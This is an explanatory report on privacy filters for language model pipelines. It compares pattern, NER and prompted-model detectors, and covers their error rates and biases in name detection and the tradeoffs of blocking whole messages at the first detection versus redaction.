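# Zero-tolerance privacy filtering in language model pipelines and its tradeoffs

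## What a privacy filter does and where it sits

A privacy filter is software that scans the text going into or out of a language model for personal data and acts on what it finds. Language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they write text in reply to the text they are given (the prompt). Most users send their prompts over the internet to machines owned by the company offering the model or by a cloud firm, so an outsider has the prompt before the model replies. According to *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026), which compares eight ways of protecting prompts, the company may log the prompt for debugging, keep it, use it to improve the model, or surrender it in a legal case.

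Filters differ in what they do after a detection. A zero-tolerance policy, or block on first detection, stops the whole request or response if any text in it looks like personal data. Other policies remove or replace the detail and let the rest of the message through, and a few are designed to assess whether the particular disclosure is appropriate.

### Personal data and identifiers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in its *CHAPTER I General provisions*, defines personal data broadly, as any information relating to a person who can be identified "directly or indirectly". The usual American term is personally identifiable information (PII), which most software makers have also adopted. *De-Identifying Government Datasets* (Garfinkel, Near and colleagues, 2023), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, follows federal policy in defining PII as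 information that can "distinguish or trace an individual's identity", alone or in combination with other information about that person. The two definitions overlap heavily, but the American one is based on whether information can help identify someone, while the European one also covers information such as a diagnosis that relates to a patient but wouldn't help anyone work out who the patient is.

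The EU's definition of personal data has been in dispute. The European Commission proposed that data need not count as personal merely because someone could use it to identify an individual. In October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states had agreed to insist on the existing definition and that the European Parliament had not yet settled its position.

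A direct identifier points to one person by itself: a full name, an email address, a passport number. An indirect identifier, such as a job, a town or a rare illness, does so only in combination with other details. Statisticians learned to take indirect identifiers seriously in the 1990s. Agencies had begun to publish individual survey answers and administrative records with little more than the names and Social Security numbers removed, and Garfinkel and colleagues recount that researchers identified some of the people by triangulating what remained. Matching such a record to a person is called re-identification. Garfinkel and colleagues also write that "all information is potentially identifying information", which makes it hard to list what a filter should look for.

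An invented customer of an online pharmacy shows the difficulty. She writes to its chat assistant:

> "I'm Dana Whitfield, the only vet in Ardmore. Order 48812 went to my old address, 12 Elm Road, and my father's Parkinson's medicine was in it."

Her name is a direct identifier. Filters generally treat a street address as one too, although someone else now lives at this one. The order number is a direct identifier only for people who can open the pharmacy's records. "The only vet in Ardmore" is the indirect identifier. Many people are vets and many live in Ardmore, but the full phrase describes one person, and local business listings would supply her name. The phrase doesn't look like an identifier because it contains no digits, street or personal name.

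The medicine concerns Dana's father, who did not write the message. The message still discloses his illness, and anyone who can find Dana can find him. The GDPR has a separate term, "data concerning health", for information that reveals a person's health status. A filter could also mistake the name of the illness for a person's name, because Parkinson's disease is named after a doctor, James Parkinson, and the word looks like a surname, with its capital letter and possessive ending.

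### Detector, threshold and action

A filter has three parts: a detector, a confidence threshold and an action. The detector marks spans (continuous stretches of text, such as a name or a phone number) that look like personal data. It usually gives each span a type, such as person or address, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The filter ignores spans that score below the threshold. The action is what the filter does with the remaining spans or with the message around them. The parts can come from different suppliers. For example, OpenAI (2026) released a detector that marks spans and leaves the surrounding system to mask them, replace them, raise an alert or call in a human reviewer.

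Recall and precision measure how well a detector works. Recall is the share of the personal data that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its marks that are personal data. Dana's message holds five pieces of personal data: her name, the remark about the only vet, the order number, the street address and her father's illness. Suppose a detector scores "Dana Whitfield" at 0.95 as a name, "12 Elm Road" at 0.85 as an address, "Parkinson's" at 0.55 as a name, and "48812" at 0.35 as an account number. Its recall and precision then depend on where the operator sets the threshold.

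| Threshold | Spans marked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Name, address, "Parkinson's", order number | 3 of 4 (75%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| 0.5 | Name, address, "Parkinson's" | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 0.8 | Name, address | 2 of 2 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

Raising the threshold generally makes the filter find less personal data and produce fewer false positives, though not at every step, as the middle row shows. NVIDIA sets the default in its filtering software at 0.2 and advises a higher figure to reduce false positives. Operators can also set a separate threshold for each type of data. A sample configuration in LiteLLM's *PII, PHI Masking* uses 0.8 for credit card numbers and 0.6 for email addresses.

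Recall here cannot exceed 60% at any threshold, because this detector has no category for a remark like "the only vet in Ardmore". Real detectors have similar gaps. According to AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters*, the manual for one commercial filter, a city alone does not count as an address, and customers must write their own pattern to catch booking numbers.

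The figures also depend on the scorer. The table treats "Parkinson's" as a wrong mark because the detector took a disease for a person, but a scorer who ignored types could count it as a hit on the father's illness. A scorer who counted only direct identifiers as present would give the top row a recall of 100%. A recall figure therefore means little without the list of items the scorer counted as present. Recall still matters because whatever the detector misses goes through unfiltered. Agyemang and colleagues give an example for redaction in which 95% recall on email addresses means that 5% of them leak.

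A zero-tolerance policy blocks Dana's message at all three thresholds, since her name alone is enough. The threshold matters when the only span is a doubtful one. "My father's Parkinson's medicine never came" is blocked at 0.5, although it names nobody, but passes at 0.8. "The only vet in Ardmore is still waiting for her father's pills" passes at any setting, because the detector finds nothing in it. The "zero" in zero tolerance is the number of detections the policy allows, so personal data that the detector misses can still get through.

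Blocking is one action among several. With a detector that marks the name, the order number and the street address and leaves "Parkinson's" alone, four approaches would treat the message as follows:

- Blocking: the model receives nothing, and Dana sees a notice that her message contains personal data.
- Redaction: "I'm [PERSON_1], the only vet in Ardmore. Order [ORDER_1] went to my old address, [ADDRESS_1], and my father's Parkinson's medicine was in it."
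- Pseudonymization: "I'm Laura Bennett, the only vet in Ardmore. Order 73056 went to my old address, 8 Mill Lane, and my father's Parkinson's medicine was in it."
- Contextual judgement: the message goes whole to the pharmacy's assistant, which needs most of it to trace the parcel, but not to a public web search.

Redaction means removing a span or replacing it with a placeholder such as [PERSON_1]. In this report, pseudonymization means replacing the span with a surrogate, which is an invented but realistic value. The GDPR uses the term more broadly, for any processing after which nobody can tie the data to a person without additional information that the holder keeps separately and protects. A placeholder can therefore also qualify under the GDPR if the operator keeps the key separate and protected.

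Contextual judgement draws on the theory of contextual integrity, which holds that a flow of information is acceptable when it fits the norms of the setting in which the person shared it. Blocking, redaction and pseudonymization can work from the text alone, but contextual judgement also requires the software to know who will receive the text and why.

### Positions in the pipeline and the leaks feared there

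Between Dana's keyboard and the model's reply, text changes hands several times, and an operator can put a filter at any of the handovers.

| Position | Text the filter scans | Leak feared |
|---|---|---|
| User prompt | What the user types or pastes | Exposure to the model provider |
| Retrieved documents | Records the system looks up and adds to the prompt | Exposure to the provider; disclosure to another user |
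| Tool calls | Data passing between the model and other programs | Exposure to outside services |
| Model output | The reply | Disclosure to another user; repetition of training data |
| Logs | Saved prompts, replies and traces | Stored copies; re-identification |
| Training data | Collected documents and past conversations | Repetition of training data; re-identification |

A prompt can expose private details to the model provider. Agyemang and colleagues assume a provider that is "curious but not actively malicious". It does not target individuals, but it logs requests, may retain them, and may receive a subpoena. Network encryption does not prevent this leak, because it protects against eavesdroppers and the provider is the intended recipient. The filter therefore has to run before the text leaves the user's computer or the employer's network. A filter on the provider's own servers runs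 too late to keep the text from the provider, though it may still keep a detail out of the logs. A filter also cannot hide what the provider knows by other means, such as the name of the firm that pays the bill.

Users disclose a lot of personal information without meaning to. In *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations*, an expert report commissioned by the European Data Protection Board, Barberá (2025) mentions names, addresses, financial information and medical details, and recommends warning users and automatically detecting such information at the point of entry.

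Many assistants look things up before they answer. The system searches a store of documents, adds what it finds to the prompt and sends everything to the model. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. Dana's complaint might bring up her order history, and a careless search for "Whitfield" might bring up another customer's. Barberá points to personal information in the store, insecure copies of queries and retrieved documents, and outside search services that may log what they receive. A filter that scans only what Dana types misses all of this, so some systems, including NVIDIA's, can also scan the retrieved passages.

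A model makes tool calls when it works as an agent, operating other programs on the user's behalf. In Barberá's example, an agent booking a trip to Amsterdam sends travel preferences to a flight system and dates to a hotel system. Without a check on each field, it may send either system more than the job requires, and the company receiving the data may protect it less well. Yet a tool often needs the details that a filter removes. A courier, for example, cannot collect a parcel if the filter has replaced the address with [ADDRESS_1]. LangChain, a maker of agent software, documents an arrangement that hides a social security number from the model and restores it when a tool runs. Developers therefore choose which recipient will not see the data when they decide where to place a filter. They can make that choice by accident, because the filter in LangChain's *PIIMiddleware* scans user input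 by default but doesn't check replies or tool results unless someone turns those checks on.

A model's reply can contain personal data from a retrieved record, an earlier conversation, the training data, or the model's own inference. An output filter is the last chance to stop that data before a person reads it. However, the assistant may properly read Dana's address back to Dana but must not read it to a stranger, and the detector marks the same span in both cases because the words are identical.

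Barberá notes that a provider may log prompts and replies to find errors, and worries about intruders, access by unauthorised staff, and indefinite retention. One complaint about a parcel reveals little, but a year of Dana's logged messages could reveal her father's decline. An agent's memory raises the same concern, because sensitive details build up when one session runs across many tasks. Copies can also end up in places few users would think of. Agyemang and colleagues list as a threat a software component that quietly sends information about prompts to a monitoring company. A filter in front of the model can't remove a copy that the pharmacy's own server has already saved.

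Some of those logs become training data, alongside documents from the web and elsewhere. Barberá writes that providers often filter and anonymize conversations before reusing them, but doing this poorly leaves identifiable people in the data. The concern is that a model may memorize passages from its training data and later reproduce them. All or part of Dana's complaint could then appear in an answer to a stranger. Filtering at this stage has the practical advantage of running in bulk, with no customer waiting for a reply. However, the filter has to catch personal information before training, because deleting a log entry afterwards does not remove the passage from a model that has already trained on it.

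People can be re-identified from filtered text wherever it is stored. Redacting the pharmacy's log as above removes the name, the order number and the street address, but the log still records that the only vet in Ardmore has a father with Parkinson's.

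## How detectors find personal data and how often they err

Published error rates for the same detector can differ widely. In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report that Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, caught every piece of personal data they scored in 100 invented resumes. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) ran it on 1,067 real police narratives, and it left at least one name in 71.3% of them. Both results are credible. The police narratives were longer and messier, and Walia's team counted documents with any miss, while Yashwant's team counted individual items.

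### Patterns and checksums

The simplest detectors search for patterns written as regular expressions, or regexes. A regex for an email address describes some characters, an @ sign, a domain name and an ending of two or more letters, and the software marks any text that fits. This method needs no training, takes a fraction of a millisecond on a short document, and uses rules that an auditor can read.

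Many harmless numbers have the same format as a card number, so a detector can also apply a checksum, an arithmetic test that valid numbers pass and most others fail. For payment cards, the software starts from the right, doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The total must be a multiple of ten. The standard test number 4111 1111 1111 1111 gives 30 and passes. Changing its last digit to 2 gives 31, so the detector can discard the match. About nine in ten random strings of digits fail the test.

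Phone numbers, postcodes and dates generally have no checksum, but a pattern can require particular text nearby. The ZIP code pattern that Yashwant and colleagues wrote matches only after a state abbreviation, as in "TN 38103". Their date-of-birth pattern matches only after "DOB" or "Date of birth", so it skips employment dates, but it would also miss "I was born on 17 April 1991".

Patterns can miss many identifiers in real documents. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Houston, in which annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. Regexes alone had a precision of 96.4%, meaning nearly everything they marked was right, but a recall of 57.4%, meaning they missed more than two in five identifiers.

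### Named-entity recognition

Personal names have no fixed format, so detectors find them using named-entity recognition (NER). An NER model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores each token against labels such as person, place and organisation. It learns to do this from text that people have labelled. For example, it can learn that a capitalised word after "Dear" is probably a person's name without anyone writing a rule for it.

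Detectors need context because many names are also ordinary words. Walia and colleagues give the example of "Will", which a filter should remove when it is a man's name and keep when it is a verb. *PRvL* (Garza, Kotal and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of language models as redactors, uses the example of "Jordan", which may be a person or a country.

An NER model performs worse on text unlike its training data. When Palacios and colleagues added the NER model from spaCy, a popular free language-processing library, to their regexes, recall rose from 57.4% to 77.3%, but precision fell from 96.4% to 34.4%. The combination produced 7,832 false positives, about 78 per note, because a general-purpose model mislabels drugs, diagnoses and body parts as named entities. A hospital note has dozens of words that can cause this error, like "Parkinson's" in Dana Whitfield's message to the pharmacy.

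### Presidio and the resume study

Presidio combines the two methods. Yashwant and colleagues describe it as running an NER model, usually spaCy's, alongside pattern recognizers for particular formats. It rejects matches that fail a checksum and uses nearby context words to adjust a match's score. A separate component replaces the spans whose scores clear the threshold, which the study set at 0.4. Presidio had no ready-made recognizer for American street addresses, ZIP codes or dates of birth in the form the researchers needed, so they added their own patterns.

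They tested four designs on a task in which a language model turns resumes into structured profiles. Each synthetic resume averaged 523 characters and contained nine scored pieces of personal data, along with six business terms, such as skills and employers, that the designs had to preserve. All four designs could also look up the applicant's name, because the system already had it.

| Design | Personal data caught | Median time per resume |
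|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 88.9% | 0.20 ms |
| Presidio | 100% | 37.59 ms |
| Presidio for names, patterns for the rest | 100% | 30.23 ms |
| spaCy's NER for names, patterns for the rest | 100% | 13.48 ms |

Speed is a poor reason for leaving the NER model out. The language model call took a median of 9,120 milliseconds, so even Presidio added only 0.41% to the wait.

The patterns caught eight of the nine personal items in each resume, or 88.9%. They always missed the name of the one referee, whom the system did not know in advance. The rate therefore depends on how many unknown people a document mentions, and support tickets and email threads often mention such people. If each resume had listed three referees with their phone numbers, the patterns would have caught 10 of 13 items, or 77%.

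The designs with an NER model needed a stop-list to avoid false positives. spaCy mistook "jack" in "pallet jack", a piece of warehouse equipment, for a man's name. The researchers' stop-list cancels any person span containing a listed word, and with it all 600 business terms survived. But listing "jack" would also let the name of a referee called Jack through, an error that their resumes could not reveal.

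The perfect scores are little evidence of how the designs would perform on real text. The applicant's name was known and the phone numbers and addresses had regular formats, so only the referees' names really tested the NER model. The generator drew all 100 of those names from a list of five, and each appeared in the same place in the same layout. The researchers also wrote the stop-list for this kind of resume. They say the test does not cover rare names, initials or names that are also common words, and they expect all four designs to miss some items in messy real text.

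### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

OpenAI's Privacy Filter, released in April 2026 for anyone to download, uses a single neural network for every type of data. It began as a small text-generating model. OpenAI replaced the part that predicts the next word with one that assigns labels, let the network read in both directions so it could also use later words as evidence, and trained it on public and synthetic text with the personal data marked. The model has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million for any one token. It can run on a laptop, so unfiltered text need not leave the machine.

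It has eight categories: private people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Within each category, a token can begin a span, fall inside it, end it, or be the whole span. All other tokens are labeled "outside." That makes 8 × 4 + 1 = 33 labels. If each word is one token, "Dana Whitfield" should come out as begin-person and end-person, and "12 Elm Road" as begin-address, inside-address and end-address.

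The network scores every token against all 33 labels, but choosing the best label for each token separately can produce an invalid sequence. Suppose "12" scores 0.9 as begin-address and 0.1 as outside, "Elm" scores 0.5 as outside and 0.4 as inside-address, and "Road" scores 0.8 as end-address and 0.1 as outside. Choosing separately gives begin, outside, end, which leaves "Elm" out of the address. OpenAI's software uses a constrained version of the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the best-scoring sequence as a whole. The constraint allows only sequences in which every span that begins also ends. In this simplified example, begin-inside-end scores 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.288 and three outsides score 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005, so the decoder marks the whole address.

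The real decoder also adds a bonus or penalty for each step from one label to the next. Six settings control these adjustments and together determine the operating point. If an operator makes it easier to start and continue a span, the decoder marks longer and more frequent spans, which raises recall. Making it easier to stay outside a span favours precision.

None of the model's eight categories covers a job or an illness, so it isn't designed to mark "the only vet in Ardmore" or her father's diagnosis. An operator who wants these marked has to train the model further, because no setting adds a category.

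#### Benchmark scores

On PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic benchmark in six languages, OpenAI measured its filter's precision at 0.940 and recall at 0.980, counting by token. It then had GPT-5.4, another of its models, review the apparent false positives, which were spans that the filter had marked and the dataset had not. GPT-5.4 judged about 10,000 of them to be real personal data, and human reviewers agreed with all 100 of the judgements they checked. Excluding those spans helped raise precision to 0.968. OpenAI also tried using GPT-5.4 to review the labelled items that the filter had missed, but the model agreed with people only 85% of the time, and OpenAI made no correction for these misses.

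The labels have errors. In *A Comparative Study of Light-Weight Language Models for PII Masking*, Acharya and Shrestha (2025) examined another AI4Privacy dataset and found 1,150 items that its reference answers left unmasked, including 558 email addresses.

Scores fell sharply on SPY, a synthetic set of medical consultations and legal questions, to a precision of 0.414 and a recall of 0.795. Precision was low partly because SPY counts only details about the person asking the question. If a woman writes about her landlord and the filter marks the landlord's name, that counts as a mistake, although most privacy officers would want it marked. Unusual account numbers lowered recall.

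After OpenAI trained the filter on 10% of SPY's training data, precision reached 0.963 and recall 0.960. Even 1% brought both to about 0.88. Part of what the model learned must have been SPY's convention about whose details count, so these scores don't mean the filter became twice as good at recognising a name. Learning a new convention is still useful to an operator whose policy differs from OpenAI's. Further training doesn't always work so well. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, an independent evaluation on 32 benchmarks, Uppala (2026) trained a different model on the medical part of SPY and got an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, no higher than 0.477.

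The showcase example in OpenAI's announcement is a work email in which the filter masks a product launch date and a project file's reference number. OpenAI defines a private date as a date of birth or another date that identifies a private person. A launch date doesn't obviously qualify, and anyone who asked a language model to summarise the email would want the date included.

#### Clues and languages

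OpenAI also measured how much the filter depends on nearby words. It wrote short English examples in which a phrase such as "my home landline number" came before the number, after it, or not at all. The table gives recall.

| Type of data | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.962 |
| Name | 0.994 | 0.955 | 0.885 |
| Phone number | 0.919 | 0.574 | 0.318 |
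| Date | 0.894 | 0.496 | 0.220 |
| Address | 0.414 | 0.368 | 0.214 |
| All eight categories | 0.863 | 0.705 | 0.584 |

An email address is recognizable by its format, but a bare string of digits could be anything. The filter found fewer than a third of the phone numbers that came without a clue to what they were. Such messages occur when an assistant asks for a phone number and the user types only the digits. A filter that scans each message separately doesn't have the question as context. In another test, the writer said that "marigold" would stand for an account number and gave the number much later. Recall dropped as the gap between the two grew.

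Unusual formatting also caused misses. Recall was 0.674 when the writer spelled digits out as words ("two six eight") and 0.631 when extra spaces broke up the text. Both can happen without bad intent, since people dictate phone numbers and paste text from badly scanned files.

Across the six languages of PII-Masking-300k, recall varied little, from 0.937 for Dutch to 0.969 for French. It varied more among languages with little or no coverage in the training data, at 0.931 for Portuguese, 0.856 for Arabic and 0.801 for Hausa. When the clue came before the data, English scored 0.956, Arabic 0.719 and Turkish 0.715.

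Uppala reports far worse results on encyclopedia-style text, with an F1 for names of 0.04 in Persian, which uses the Arabic script, and 0.03 in Ukrainian. English scored only 0.40 on the same material, which suggests that the test suits the filter badly, since encyclopedias are mostly about public figures and OpenAI designed the filter to mark private people. But that can't explain why Persian scored only a tenth as high as English, and Uppala suspects gaps in the training data. Other hybrid systems are also uneven across languages. *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (2025) recorded a recall of 69% on Swedish text and 45% on Vietnamese using the same approach.

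Names and addresses were hard to detect even in English. On customer-support messages, Uppala measured an F1 of 0.975 for email addresses and 0.920 for phone numbers, but 0.394 for names and 0.304 for addresses. The filter still scored higher than Presidio on every set of personal data in the evaluation, usually by a wide margin.

### Prompted language models

A general-purpose language model can find personal data without special training. The operator writes a prompt that lists what to look for and asks the model either to replace each item with a placeholder or to list the exact strings so that ordinary software can replace them. The operator can change the policy by editing the prompt.

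Palacios and colleagues tested eight models on finding the 18 kinds of identifier listed in the American health privacy rules. The best overall, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, had 96.0% recall and 88.3% precision. Many of the identifiers it missed required local knowledge to recognize. For example, anyone who works at Texas Children's Hospital knows that "TCH" refers to it, but the prompt did not include this information. When the researchers added hospital abbreviations, building names, pager numbers and staff names to the instructions, Sonnet's misses of this kind fell from 61 to 13. They wrote the new instructions after studying errors on the same 100 notes, so a hospital that adopted the method should expect a smaller gain at first.

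The reference answers were also incomplete. The models removed 414 identifiers that the annotators had not marked, and the scoring had counted these as false positives. An expert reviewed 49 of them and found that all were genuine. The team then re-annotated the ten notes with the most disagreement, and the original prompt's recall on them dropped from 0.972 to 0.847, although its output was no worse than before. The drop across all 100 notes would probably be smaller, because the team chose these ten for their disagreement. Still, trained annotators working with an oncologist had overlooked the hospital's own initials, and any recall figure leaves out the identifiers that annotators miss.

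A model that generates text can make errors that a labelling model cannot. Garza and colleagues describe a model that added a masked name to the end of "Thank you for your interest", though the original named nobody. One of the models in the hospital test cut its output short. The redaction software built by Walia and colleagues guards against such errors by comparing each output with the original, ignoring the placeholders, and trying again if more than a tenth of the characters have changed.

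Prompting a large model is also slow. In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) compared detectors on American hospital discharge summaries. Llama-70B, a large open model from Meta, processed about 10 words a second with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.97. BERT, a much smaller model they had trained on similar notes, processed 2,048 words a second and scored 0.99 on both. If an outside company runs the prompted model, that company also receives the unfiltered text, so Garza and colleagues recommend running open models on the operator's own machines.

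### Counting by token, span or document

Suppose a detector marks "Elm Road" in Dana's message but misses the "12". Token-level scoring credits it with finding two thirds of the address. Exact-span scoring gives it no credit because the boundaries are wrong, while lenient scoring, which accepts any overlap, gives it full credit. If the marked text is removed, someone looking for the house would still have to guess the street.

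Scoring by token or by exact span can change the result substantially. On a set of passwords and keys left in computer code, OpenAI's filter had an F1 of 0.842 by token and 0.617 by exact span. On PII-Masking-300k, it scored 0.960 by token and 0.926 by span. Uppala got 0.855 when matching exact character positions on 2,000 examples from the same source.

Detectors score lower on whole documents than on individual names, because one miss fails the whole document. If a detector finds 98% of names and its misses are independent, the chance that it finds all 20 names in a report is 0.98^20, or about 67%. About a third of such reports would therefore leak at least one name. The true share could be lower because misses tend to cluster. For example, a detector that misses an unusual surname once may miss it every time it appears.

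The police narratives were a test of this kind. Each had at least 250 words. Walia and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to find names left after redaction, and corrected its judgements statistically using a sample labelled by people. OpenAI's Privacy Filter left at least one name in 66.6% of the narratives, compared with 71.3% for Presidio and 22.8% for a redaction tool that prompts GPT-5.4. The researchers' own software, which prompts GPT-4.1 with instructions written for police reports, left one in 2.1%, but they had refined it on these same narratives. The Privacy Filter's result may understate its accuracy if it left some names in because it classified those people as public figures.

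For redaction, the document score matters most. But a zero-tolerance policy blocks the whole message if the detector finds anything, so personal data escapes only when the detector misses every item. If recall is 60% and misses are independent, this happens with about 1% of messages that contain five identifiers and 40% of messages that contain one. Blocking therefore works best against long pastes with many identifiers and worst against short messages with a single name.

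### Names that detectors miss more often

Average recall can hide large differences between groups of people. *In the Name of Fairness* (Xiao, Lim and colleagues, 2023) tested nine detectors on 16,000 notes, made by filling the name slots in 100 hospital discharge notes from 16 sets of names that varied by gender, race, popularity and decade. Most detectors showed statistically significant gaps by race and by popularity. On average, they were better at finding rare names associated with White Americans than more common names associated with Asian Americans. NeuroNER, a clinical tool, found 94.4% of names overall, but its recall for the four racial groups differed from that figure by an average of 4.5 percentage points. For flair, a general NER library, the average difference was 0.6 points.

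The detectors had the most trouble with names that are also English words. The two names they missed most often both had the first name "An", and "Cleveland Spikes" ranked fifth. To test whether this explained the racial gap, the researchers gave the White, Black and Asian name sets the same number of such names, but the gap remained.

Customer-service text shows a similar pattern. Mansfield, Paullada and Howell (2022), in *Behind the Mask*, put names into 32 sentences from real support chats and tested Presidio and the commercial services of Amazon and Google. Google's service missed 51.2% of first names associated with Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders, and 18.6% of White-associated names of similar frequency. Amazon's missed 38.2% and 25.3% respectively. Presidio's difference on that comparison was not statistically significant, but in another sample it missed 29.5% of Black-associated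 names and 20.0% of White-associated ones. All three systems detected full names more reliably. Among members of Congress, Google's service missed 12.1% of Asian American and Pacific Islander names and 6.7% of names in the group labelled "White/Other". Mansfield and colleagues also cite a 2020 study of general named-entity recognition by Mishra and others, in which every model recognised White-associated names more often.

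The commercial services may well have improved since those tests. The newer study by Zambare and colleagues suggests that the underlying problem persists but is fairly easy to fix. They kept hospital notes in English but replaced the names, addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers with ones typical of speakers of five other languages. The table gives recall.

| Detector | Mandarin | Spanish | Hindi | French | Bengali |
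|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on US identifiers | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Presidio | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Llama-70B, prompted | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The researchers scored Presidio only on the types of data that it masks, so its row is not strictly comparable with the others. BERT's result is striking because the same model had found 99% of American identifiers. Training it on notes with identifiers from several origins raised its recall to at least 0.98 for each of the five, even when the origin being tested was left out of the training. Leaving it out matters because a program generated all the identifiers from fixed lists, so a model trained on every origin might have memorized the names. Differences between men's and women's names were generally below five points.

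Xiao and colleagues had similarly found that training NeuroNER on clinical text with varied names raised its recall from 0.953 to 0.978 and more than halved its racial gap. Training it on the same text with only popular names lowered recall to 0.865 and widened the gap. The remedy is to train on varied names, and an operator can check for the problem by running its customers' names through the detector.

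### What a lower threshold costs

Lowering a detector's threshold raises recall but also produces more false positives. As recall approaches 100%, each further gain usually adds more false positives than the last, because the detector has already found the easy items.

Editing a prompt has a similar effect. In the hospital test, when Palacios and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to look for local identifiers as well, its recall rose from 0.958 to 0.975 and its precision fell from 0.881 to 0.807. The notes contained 5,322 identifiers, so the model found roughly 90 more and made roughly 550 more marks that counted as false, or six for each extra identifier found. The real ratio was lower, because some of the marks counted as false were on identifiers that the annotators had overlooked. A further instruction, with examples of what not to remove, raised precision to 0.829 and lowered recall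 by only 0.006. Changing a threshold can't do that, because it only moves the cut-off along the detector's existing scores, while better instructions or more training can change the scores.

Benchmarks tend to overstate precision because they are full of personal data. The AI4Privacy training set that Acharya and Shrestha audited averages almost 13 masked items per sample, while most messages in ordinary traffic may have none. Suppose a filter stops 95% of the messages that contain personal data and wrongly stops 2% of those that don't. If half of 1,000 messages contain personal data, it stops 475 correctly and 10 by mistake. If only 50 do, the same filter stops about 48 correctly and 19 by mistake, so more than a quarter of its blocks are errors. An operator therefore needs to measure precision on its own traffic, including messages without personal data.

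The right threshold also depends on what happens after a detection. With redaction, a false positive removes a word or two, and a hospital preparing notes for release might reasonably accept several false positives for each extra name it catches. Under a zero-tolerance policy, the same false positive blocks the whole message, so a threshold that suits redaction can make blocking unworkable.

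## Blocking the whole message at the first detection

A zero-tolerance policy is often a single setting in a larger product. AWS rents out language models through Amazon Bedrock, which includes a checking layer called Guardrails. OpenAI publishes a code library of the same name that developers can add to their own programs. Both can block a message or redact it with placeholders, which the vendors call masking.

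### From detection to refusal

Suppose Dana Whitfield's pharmacy runs its assistant on Bedrock and has set names to Block. When she sends her message about the lost parcel, Bedrock runs all the pharmacy's chosen checks in parallel to reduce the wait, and one of them finds "Dana Whitfield". According to AWS, Bedrock then discards the model call and returns a message the pharmacy wrote beforehand, such as "Please remove personal information and try again". Dana receives that message instead of help finding her parcel.

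The block also keeps the rest of the message from the model, including "the only vet in Ardmore", which redaction would have let through.

Dana may not know what to remove. The pharmacy writes one message for blocked prompts and can write another for blocked replies, but the same guardrail may also check for things other than personal data, so each message has to fit every kind of block. A developer can make the app more specific, because Bedrock returns the matched text to the pharmacy's software. AWS does this so that the application can act on the match, for example by highlighting "Dana Whitfield" on the screen. LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards requests to many companies' models, returns an error that includes the type of data, such as a credit card number, and the name of the filter that blocked the request.

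OpenAI's library leaves more to the developer. According to *Contains PII*, the manual page for OpenAI's personal-data check, the library detects personal data with Presidio and masks it by default. If the developer turns on blocking, a detection triggers a "tripwire". The library then raises an exception, an error signal that interrupts the program, and the developer has to write code to catch it and respond to the user. Developers can also suppress the tripwire and handle the detection themselves.

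Blocking mode alone doesn't guarantee zero tolerance. The sample configuration for OpenAI's check lists email addresses, phone numbers, US social security numbers, card numbers, card security codes and bank codes. Dana's message contains none of these, so with that list it would go through whole. The check can also fail to run, perhaps because someone mistyped a setting. According to an October 2025 version of the manual, OpenAI's library treats this failure as "no detection" by default and carries on. An operator who wants zero tolerance has to change that default, because otherwise messages go through unchecked whenever the detector fails.

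Blocking a reply is harder when the assistant displays text as the model writes it. The software company Redpanda describes one solution in its *Agentic Data Plane*. The gateway holds each batch of text until it passes the check. If a batch fails, the user sees the fixed message in its place and the reply ends. The earlier batches stay on the screen, including any names the filter missed in them.

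### When the vendors recommend blocking

AWS suggests blocking for uses such as general questions and answers based on public documents, and masking for uses such as summaries of conversations between customers and service agents. This makes sense because a question about a public document seldom needs anyone's private details, while service conversations are full of them, so a blocking filter would leave little to summarize.

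OpenAI tells developers to mask personal data in what users type and to block replies that contain it, partly because its library can't mask replies. Bedrock can mask both, so its customers can choose whether to mask or block replies.

Neither vendor recommends blocking everything. Bedrock has 31 built-in types of data, and the operator can block, mask or only report each one, with different settings for prompts and replies. The types include ages and web addresses, so an operator who set all 31 to Block would block "My son is 12 years old, what should he read?" and any message containing a link. The report-only setting, which AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* calls detect mode, lets an operator count how many messages a block would stop before blocking any customer's message.

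### False alarms grow with length

A detector that rarely errs on a single sentence can still block a large share of long documents. Let *f* be the chance that it wrongly marks something in a clean sentence. The sentence passes with probability 1 − *f*. If errors in different sentences are independent, all *n* sentences pass with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the filter blocks a clean text with probability

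1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

At *f* = 0.5%, or one sentence in 200, the filter blocks about 5% of clean ten-sentence emails, 18% of clean 40-sentence texts and 63% of clean 200-sentence texts. To keep the last figure under 5%, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one clean sentence in 3,900.

With redaction, the same detector would leave one needless placeholder, on average, in a clean text of 200 sentences.

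Real errors are not independent. If a detector mistakes a drug's name for a person's name, it will probably do so each time the drug appears, so false detections are concentrated in some documents. For a given average error rate, this clustering lowers the share of documents that a filter blocks. It also makes the blocks more predictable and, for some users, permanent. A nurse who writes about Parkinson's disease every day could have nearly every message blocked, while a colleague in another ward has none blocked.

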